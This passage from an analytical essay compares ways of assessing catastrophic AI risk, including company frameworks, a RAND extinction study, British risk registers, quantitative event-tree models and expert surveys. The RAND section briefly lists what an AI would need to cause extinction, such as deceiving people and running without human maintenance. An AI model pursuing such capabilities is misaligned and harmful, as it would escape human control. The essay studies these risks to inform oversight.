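Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune in April 2025 that the downgrade seemed a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and the media, argued that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be much more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Mowshowitz's complaint that the framework leaves out whatever isn't specific and measurable also applies here.

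OpenAI can address part of this well by watching for organised campaigns after release and closing the accounts involved. The company can learn more this way than from a test before release, which can't show who will use a model, which audience they will target or whether anyone will believe them.

But removing persuasion from the tracked list could also deprive outsiders of regular results showing whether new models are becoming more persuasive, which is the trend Etzioni's objection is about. OpenAI promises to publish its capability test results for every tracked category with each major release, but it makes no such promise about persuasion in the framework. It could have kept publishing the persuasion results without making them a condition of release.

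Persuasion also remains a step in other pathways. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when a plan requires it. Meta lists large-scale fraud as a cybersecurity outcome, including scams in which criminals slowly win a victim's trust before taking their money. AI could automate choosing victims, talking to them and moving the funds. The ability to manipulate people therefore meets Meta's criteria when the result is stolen money, which is easy to count.

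### Manipulation returns through the law

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which again covered manipulation. It explains how OpenAI's practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of OpenAI's own policy.

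| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from one incident |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, without capability levels |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Included, with threat models still under research |
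| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, autonomy in the Research Categories | Included, with levels that are mostly exploratory |

In the new document, OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. This is much of what the company had moved out of the Preparedness Framework. The EU's Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so its place on the list no longer depended on OpenAI's five criteria.

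However, the law couldn't provide a test. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three kinds of risk, but says that it is still at an early stage with manipulation. The new framework's upper two levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the old one, which had no threshold for manipulation. OpenAI repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

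This history suggests that the 2025 decision reflected how well persuasion suited one company's procedure, rather than a finding that the danger was small. It also shows a drawback of exclusion, since a tracked danger gets thresholds, tests and someone whose job is to improve them. A year after persuasion lost that status, OpenAI had to describe its approach to it as exploratory. The subject may simply be hard, since OpenAI uses the same word for most of its loss-of-control levels, but the exclusion can't have helped.

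### The rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the company said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The reasons were the Hugging Face breach and signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites both as evidence of growing risk. OpenAI, which dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July, plans to involve outside organisations in the revision.

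In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026, it linked to the April 2025 framework, so it had apparently not made the update. But it described stronger safeguards for Astra in the same announcement.

OpenAI has since written more about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration for now and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

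OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a review at each of three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in isolated environments. If it passes a safety review, employees can use it for practical work, and after another review the company can release it to the public. At each stage the company asks whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to.

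A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to argue that the model is safe enough, whereas under the five criteria a danger has to qualify before anyone tracks it. A reviewer could reject the developer's argument for omitting a danger that nobody can measure, which would help with categories such as autonomous replication. But no safety case can cover every imaginable danger, so the developer still has to choose which ones to include and could end up using much the same criteria.

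OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by 18 November 2026, so it is too early to say whether the company will keep the five criteria. OpenAI called the framework "a living document" in 2025, and it may change only the thresholds or only the criteria.

### Scores from intuition

Other analysts grade catastrophic scenarios without a gate. In a report on AI misuse written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent extreme suffering, Martin gives each scenario two scores from 1 to 10. One is for its likelihood and the other is for the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe. Martin describes the scores as intuition.

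This is a much looser use of the method. A scenario doesn't have to pass a test to stay in the report, and nobody has to act on the scores. They are useful mainly because they show one person's priorities. If, hypothetically, Martin had given a military coup 7 for likelihood and an engineered pandemic 3, an expert on coups could ask why the gap was so wide. Meta and OpenAI publish no grades for the individual criteria, so their critics have less detail to question.

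A 7 for likelihood could mean a 70% chance, or only that the scenario seems more likely than most of the others. Without written definitions of each score, a second analyst could agree with every argument in the report and still choose different numbers. It is therefore honest to call the scores intuition, and a difference of one or two points means very little.

The second score concerns the chance of one extreme outcome, so it isn't a severity grade either. A scenario that would certainly kill 50 million people but almost certainly leave civilisation able to recover should get a low score.

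### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to the survival of the human species. They looked at three routes: nuclear war, engineered diseases, and deliberate changes to the climate. For each, they drew on published research and RAND's own specialists.

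This design makes the analyst look for obstacles. A pathway to extinction fails if even a few viable groups of people survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many of them in isolated places. An AI system trying to cause extinction would still have to find them. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors too, even if every existing warhead were used. In the climate route, factories would produce huge quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. That could make the planet uninhabitable, but people would have time to notice and respond.

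The researchers couldn't show that AI would definitely create an extinction threat by any of these routes, but they couldn't rule it out. They identified four things an AI system would need to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintenance. People can watch for these even if they can't estimate the probability of extinction.

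The result does not imply that extinction is unlikely. The study could neither show that extinction would occur nor rule it out, which is compatible with almost any probability, and its three routes are not the only possible ones. The study is more useful for its list of obstacles. It also shows how much the result depends on the outcome an analyst chooses, because all three routes could kill billions of people without meeting a test for extinction.

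The list of four needs helps explain the dispute over persuasion. A company that screens persuasion as a danger in itself may decide to leave it out, while a researcher who works backwards from extinction finds it among the requirements. Both can be right, because the company is looking for a complete pathway to catastrophe and the researcher is looking for one link in a pathway.

### British risk registers

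The British government once formally graded some risks by plausibility. Editions of its National Risk Register from the first half of the 2010s had two charts. One showed natural hazards and major accidents by their relative likelihood over the next five years, and the other showed terrorist and other malicious attacks by their "relative plausibility" over the same period. Both charts also graded impact.

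The different words reflected different evidence. Officials can estimate how often a river will overflow by counting its floods over a century. A count of past attacks is a poorer guide, because attackers choose their targets, respond to defences and may try something nobody has tried. The two charts also made it hard to compare a flood with a bomb, a drawback in a document meant to help people set priorities.

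More recent editions put both types of risk on one matrix. The 2023 register places the reasonable worst case of each risk in one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. For malicious attacks, officials consider whether anyone intends to carry out the attack and is capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is.

The single matrix hides a difference in timing. The 2023 register assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of happening within two years and a flood has a 5% chance within five. They get the same grade for likelihood, but over two years the flood's chance is only

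$$1 - 0.95^{2/5} \approx 0.02$$

The attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely as the flood over the same period. A reader who knows about the two timescales can allow for this.

The change is some evidence against the view that officials can only describe deliberate attacks in words. But the British government has intelligence agencies that follow particular groups, and it looks only two years ahead. Most of the attacks in the register also have precedents somewhere. An analyst considering the first AI-enabled pandemic has none of these advantages, so the British practice is more an example of what better evidence makes possible than a model for every analyst.

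### Where the screens differ

All these analysts describe a scenario before judging it, and they assess its consequences separately from its likelihood. They differ most in the criteria they set and in what happens after a scenario meets them.

| Use | What the scenario has to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Meet four criteria | The company tests relevant models and may hold one back |
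| OpenAI | Meet five criteria | The company tests relevant models and may halt development |
| Martin | Nothing, since every scenario gets two scores | Readers can see and dispute the priorities |
| RAND | Lead conclusively to human extinction | Researchers learn which obstacles and warning signs to study |
| British register | Pose a serious risk to the country | Officials and emergency services plan for it |

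RAND requires the most severe harm, but failing its test matters very little because the researchers still describe the scenario and learn from it. The companies count much smaller catastrophes but apply several more conditions. Failing their tests matters more in practice, since under their rules a danger can't stop a release unless they have set a threshold for it.

These screens would give different results for the blackout pathway, in which a cyberattack cuts power to a region for weeks and thousands die. RAND would reject it as an extinction scenario. OpenAI would ask whether the same attackers could already do this with older tools. A British planner would not need to ask this, because hospitals would need generators whether or not the attackers had used AI.

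## How the scores differ from a quantitative risk model

The British register gives each risk a percentage band for likelihood, so it is closer to a quantitative risk model than the companies' criteria are. A full model assigns a probability to each event leading to a disaster and a loss to each possible outcome, then calculates the risk from them.

Chin notes that "risk modelling" has no universally accepted definition. One definition from finance is a mathematical representation of a system, commonly with probability distributions. The EU's Code of Practice defines it as a structured way to specify the pathways through which a risk might materialise. A graded pathway with no numbers in it could meet the Code's definition but not the financial one.

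### Building a model of the nuclear chain

The nuclear-warning chain shows how much extra work it takes to put numbers on a causal pathway. In this chain, states connect AI to early-warning systems, a system raises a false alarm, operators believe it, leaders order a launch, and the exchange escalates. All the figures in this example are invented.

The analyst first defines each event and the period in which it could happen. Suppose the period is the next twenty years, and "escalates" means the exchange kills at least ten million people within a year.

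The analyst then draws an event tree, which starts from one event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Suppose a false alarm has occurred, and each of the three remaining links has a 25% chance of happening if the previous one has.

| How the story ends | Calculation | Probability after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Operators dismiss the alarm | 0.75 | 75% |
| Operators believe it, but leaders don't launch | 0.25 × 0.75 | 18.75% |
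| Leaders launch, but fewer than ten million people die | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 | 4.69% |
| The exchange escalates | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 | 1.56% |

An analyst who scores the pathway grades only the last row. The tree also includes a smaller nuclear exchange, which is three times as likely and could still kill millions.

A fault tree works in the other direction. It starts from one event and asks what would have to go wrong to produce it, using "and" where several failures must coincide and "or" where any one is enough. Suppose operators believe a false alarm only if it looks convincing, which has a probability of 0.8, and their check against a second sensor fails. The check fails if the second sensor is also wrong (0.1) or if the crew skips the check (0.2). If these two failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

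$$0.1 + 0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

and the chance that operators believe the alarm is 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.22. Now suppose the same AI software interprets both sensors, so that when one is wrong the other is wrong half the time. The check then fails with a probability of 0.6, and operators believe the alarm with a probability of 0.48. A shared piece of software has more than doubled the danger at this link, although a panel might well grade both versions "medium".

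### From five ranges to one distribution

Nobody knows the probability of each link exactly, so the analyst gives each one a range and usually combines the ranges with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each link at random from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the probability of the whole pathway is.

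Suppose again that each of the five links has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. The pathway's probability then ranges from one in 100,000 to about three in 100. The analyst needs a further assumption to say how likely the values in between are. A log-uniform distribution treats equal ratios as equally likely, so a link's probability is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.2 and 0.4.

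| Result for the whole chain | Errors about the links are independent | Errors move together completely |
|---|---|---|
| Central 90% of results | 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 to 2 in 100 |
| Median | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Average | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 260 |

The middle column treats the analyst's errors as independent, so being wrong about the operators doesn't make the analyst any more likely to be wrong about the leaders. This is optimistic, because someone who underestimates how readily people trust a machine will probably underestimate it at both links. In the right-hand column, every link sits at the same relative position in its range. The median stays the same, but the average is about four times as high, because a chain in which all five links are near 0.5 is far more dangerous than a typical one.

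Unlike five "medium" grades, the model shows that the total is probably closer to one in 1,000 than to one in ten, and that the result depends heavily on whether the errors are related. It also shows how much a study of one link could narrow the range. With independent errors, if researchers learned the exact probability of one link, the top of the 90% range would still be about 21 times the bottom, compared with 31 times before.

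To turn the probability into a risk, the analyst adds losses. Suppose an exchange that escalates kills 10 million people with a probability of 60%, 100 million with 30% and a billion with 10%. The average toll is then 136 million. Using the average probability from the middle column, the model gives these results for the twenty years:

| Deaths | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 1,050 |
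| 100 million | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10,500 |

The expected toll is about 129,000 deaths. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from the case in which a billion people die, so an analyst with limited time should probably check that figure before refining the others.

The log-uniform shape is as arbitrary as the limits, and the model contains only one route to nuclear war. The simulation correctly combines the uncertainties it is given, but it leaves out any that the analyst didn't include. A reader might easily mistake the "90%" for a measurement, when it depends on an assumption about five ranges.

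### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers call this kind of modelling probabilistic risk assessment. It came to prominence in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for AI systems.

Quantitative risk modeling needs considerable adaptation to work for AI. An engineer can estimate how reliable a power network is by combining the known failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and it might fail in a way that nobody included in a fault tree.

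Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors work through a long list of what could make a system dangerous. The list covers the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its access to the outside world, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, assessors write scenarios forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then divide a scenario into conditional steps, for example:

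$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Assessors put the result in one of nine likelihood bands, which run from more than one in ten down to less than one in a trillion. They also choose one of six severity levels. A spreadsheet looks up the combination in a table and returns a risk level from 0 to 9.

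The method uses numerical likelihood bands, but its final risk level is another ordinal score. The report card gives the highest level that any scenario reached, so averaging can't hide a very dangerous scenario. However, a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same headline level as a system with fifty. Readers can see the difference only in a separate grid that counts the scenarios in each combination of likelihood and severity.

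When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. This is a sensible precaution in a safety review, but it pushes the results upwards, so a government shouldn't treat them as average estimates when it weighs the cost of a safeguard.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept less detail about each pathway so that they can cover many more. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The tool was an alpha version in early user testing when they described it, so their description is better evidence that such an assessment is feasible than that its results are reliable.

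### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Modellers have more to work with in cybercrime, where attacks are frequent and victims lose sums that someone can count. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The project came from SaferAI, a research organisation. Each model has four main factors:

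$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

Because the factors multiply, several modest changes can produce a large one. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as high.

The researchers first estimated the factors for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. This baseline serves the same purpose as the stated baseline in a novelty grade, but people can check its figures. The researchers then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular problems from two published tests of hacking ability. This links a test result to an estimate of harm, whereas a capability threshold only triggers safeguards.

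Nine human specialists made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, discuss them in a workshop and revise them. This takes weeks or months, so for the other scenarios the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five imaginary experts. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

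The researchers then combined the estimates in a simulation. To account for correlated errors, they took the estimates for all the factors in each run from the same expert, so an expert who was pessimistic about one factor stayed pessimistic about the others.

The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increase across the models, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor.

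The two decreases, in espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, may be partly an accident of the method. The language model sometimes predicted that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. It also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average without any change in the best guess. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution whose average is

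$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Suppose the most likely damage from an attack is $1 million, but it could be anything from nothing to $100 million. The average is about $17 million. If an estimator keeps the same best guess but ignores the rare disasters, narrowing the range to between nothing and $4 million, the average falls to $1.3 million and the attack looks about a thirteenth as harmful.

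In the ransomware scenario, the human experts and the language model gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average. The language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Once the factors were multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing it.

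Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that specialists could see where they disagree. This already works to some extent, since anyone can trace the two surprising decreases to particular estimates. A critic couldn't do that if told only that the risk had gone from "high" to "medium".

### What 272 experts thought about the next five years

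The study by Saeri and colleagues estimates the probability of catastrophic harm from AI risks but does not describe the causal pathways to it. Experts answered in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments took no additional measures against them.

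These are the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column assumes that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no additional measures | 95% interval | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
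| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for errors that all the experts share. The averages also don't show how sharply the experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic outcomes are.

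Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The experts worked on AI risks, and some volunteered for the study, so they may worry more than other specialists. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a far higher threshold of disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people.

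It is tempting to add the risks up. If all 18 had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

Nobody on the panel gave that estimate. The researchers expect the catastrophes to be correlated, but they didn't ask how likely they were to occur together. Some categories also overlap, since an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Taken at face value, the figures imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the highest single estimate, 21.5%.

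The study also does not specify the route to each catastrophe, so two experts who both said 15% may have had different events in mind. A scored pathway describes the route but does not show how likely anyone thinks it is.

### Dark speculation

All these estimates begin with a list of things that could go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that making this list is the main difficulty for the most advanced AI. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but does know what liver damage is. They think nobody has yet imagined some of the most important harms from AI, and that a probability means little until someone can describe the event it refers to.

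They give a mathematical version of this argument. In the standard theory, an analyst can add up the probabilities of different events only if the events are distinct and can be described. The analyst could meet that requirement with Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other", but in practice would still have to guess the row's probability and could hardly begin to estimate its losses.

Experience can make the list misleadingly short. People tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer has seen one kind of AI accident, which costs £1 billion and happens about once in ten years, so the expected loss is £100 million a year. Someone then describes an accident that has never happened but has a one-in-2,000 chance of happening each year and would cost £500 billion.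 It adds £250 million a year, so the insurer's original figure left out more than two-thirds of the expected loss.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that scenario writers and underwriters, who assess risks for insurance companies, take turns extending the list.

1. The writers produce a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. The underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates in the light of real events.
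4. The organisers combine the estimates into a new figure for that kind of risk.
5. They publish the story and the figure.
6. The writers produce another story, and the process repeats.

Part of this has a precedent in an American government programme for terrorism insurance, in which insurers receive a precise description of an attack that has never happened and estimate what it would cost them. They mainly estimate losses, while the underwriters in the proposal would also have to estimate a probability, which is harder.

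The proposal keeps writers and underwriters independent, which should stop people from pricing their own stories too generously. It also recommends that stories describe what could have prevented the disaster, so an underwriter can see which safeguards would have to fail. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to correct excessive fear as well as complacency, since some frightening stories will look very unlikely once someone has to price them.

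The detail in the stories could lead people to make the error from the Linda experiment, where participants judged a detailed description more probable than a general one that included it. Underwriters who priced fifty such stories might overestimate the probability of every one and still miss most of the ways a similar disaster could happen. The organisers would need to ask about the general kind of event as well as the particular story, and check that no two stories describe the same losses. In the formal model, nobody forgets a scenario or records it in too little detail to price. Real organisations will find that difficult to achieve.

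Pathway scores could be used in this process after the stories are written and before underwriters price them. Underwriters' time is expensive, and they could use the scores as a quick screen to decide which stories to price first.

### Which approach suits which task

| Task | What scores can do | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to study | Sort many pathways quickly | Show which link or loss contributes most to the uncertainty |
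| Set a tolerable level of risk | Flag pathways for review | Give a probability to compare with a limit |
| Compare costs and benefits | Identify safeguards worth costing | Estimate the harm that a safeguard would prevent |
| Add risks together | Group pathways that share a link | Calculate a total, if the analyst knows how the risks overlap |
| Learn from outcomes | Record reasons that later evidence can contradict | Make predictions about individual links |

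Scores have the clearest advantage over a quantitative model when an analyst is choosing which pathways to study. One analyst can score thirty pathways in the time nine specialists need to estimate the factors for one, and most of the thirty will never need a quantitative estimate.

A tolerable level of risk has to be stated as a number over a set period. Civil aviation, for example, requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the expert study, most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years, or about 2% a year, as intolerable. If the experts are even roughly right, we can tell that the risk is too high without a more precise model.

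When the estimate is close to the limit, a model matters more, but so do its assumptions. Suppose a government will tolerate at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of a nuclear exchange that kills ten million people. If the errors are independent, the average probability for the invented chain, spread evenly over the twenty years, is about one in 21,000 per year, which is within the limit. If the errors are correlated, it is about one in 5,200, which exceeds the limit.

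The comparison of costs and benefits can also depend on one assumption. If the exchange would kill 10 million people, the earlier £10 billion measure, which cuts the probability by a tenth, is worth buying only if the chain's probability is above one in 100, and its average is well below that. But with the average toll of 136 million from the loss table, the measure would save about 12,900 expected lives, worth £12.9 billion at £1 million each, so it is worth buying. The model shows that the decision depends on the small chance of a billion deaths, which a severity score of "high" would have concealed, but it doesn't settle whether to buy the measure.

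Ordinal scores can't be used to calculate the total expected loss from several pathways or the chance of at least one catastrophe. A quantitative risk model can calculate both. Expected losses can be added even when the pathways are related, as long as the same deaths aren't counted twice. The chance of at least one catastrophe is harder to calculate because it also depends on how often the pathways occur together.

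Catastrophes are too rare to check either approach, but people can observe some errors in a quantitative model before a catastrophe happens. Suppose 40 crews take part in a realistic exercise and only four believe the false alarm. The analyst could lower the probability of that link to about 0.1, which would reduce the average probability for the whole chain from one in 1,050 to one in 2,600. An analyst who had rated the same link "medium" might reasonably keep that rating, unless the written reasons for it specified what result would change it.

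### When to move from scores to a model

A pathway is ready for a quantitative risk model when a decision depends on its probability and counts, experiments or tested models support most of its links. Expert estimates can fill one or two gaps if the experts explain their reasons and the analyst tests how much the result would change if the estimates were wrong. The analyst also needs data for the baseline and a defensible account of which errors would be correlated.

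Ransomware comes close to meeting these conditions, because attacks are common and companies can test AI systems on the skills involved. But Murray and colleagues found the public data poor, since victims hide attacks and criminals don't report failed ones. A model of the first AI-enabled pandemic will depend far more on judgment than a ransomware model does, because it will have no past cases to draw on.

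Some pathways aren't ready for a quantitative risk model because nobody has worked out what to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares AI systems' capabilities with society's ability to control them, but notes that neither has an agreed unit, so subtracting one from the other would give a meaningless number. It also rejects a single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access for every kind of catastrophe, because a person can do great harm with an AI system that has little autonomy. An analyst should describe such pathways better before assigning them any probabilities.

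An analyst can replace only some of the scores with a quantitative model. In the blackout pathway, for example, they might model the cyberattack up to the point where the power fails, and keep a written grade for how long the outage lasts.

The law doesn't require developers to use a quantitative risk model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, they should estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate", a risk matrix or a probability distribution. This is reasonable while there is so little evidence about many pathways, because developers who had to give percentages would invent many of them. But if one company reports a "moderate" risk and another reports 2%, a regulator can't tell which is more dangerous without asking the first company what "moderate" means.
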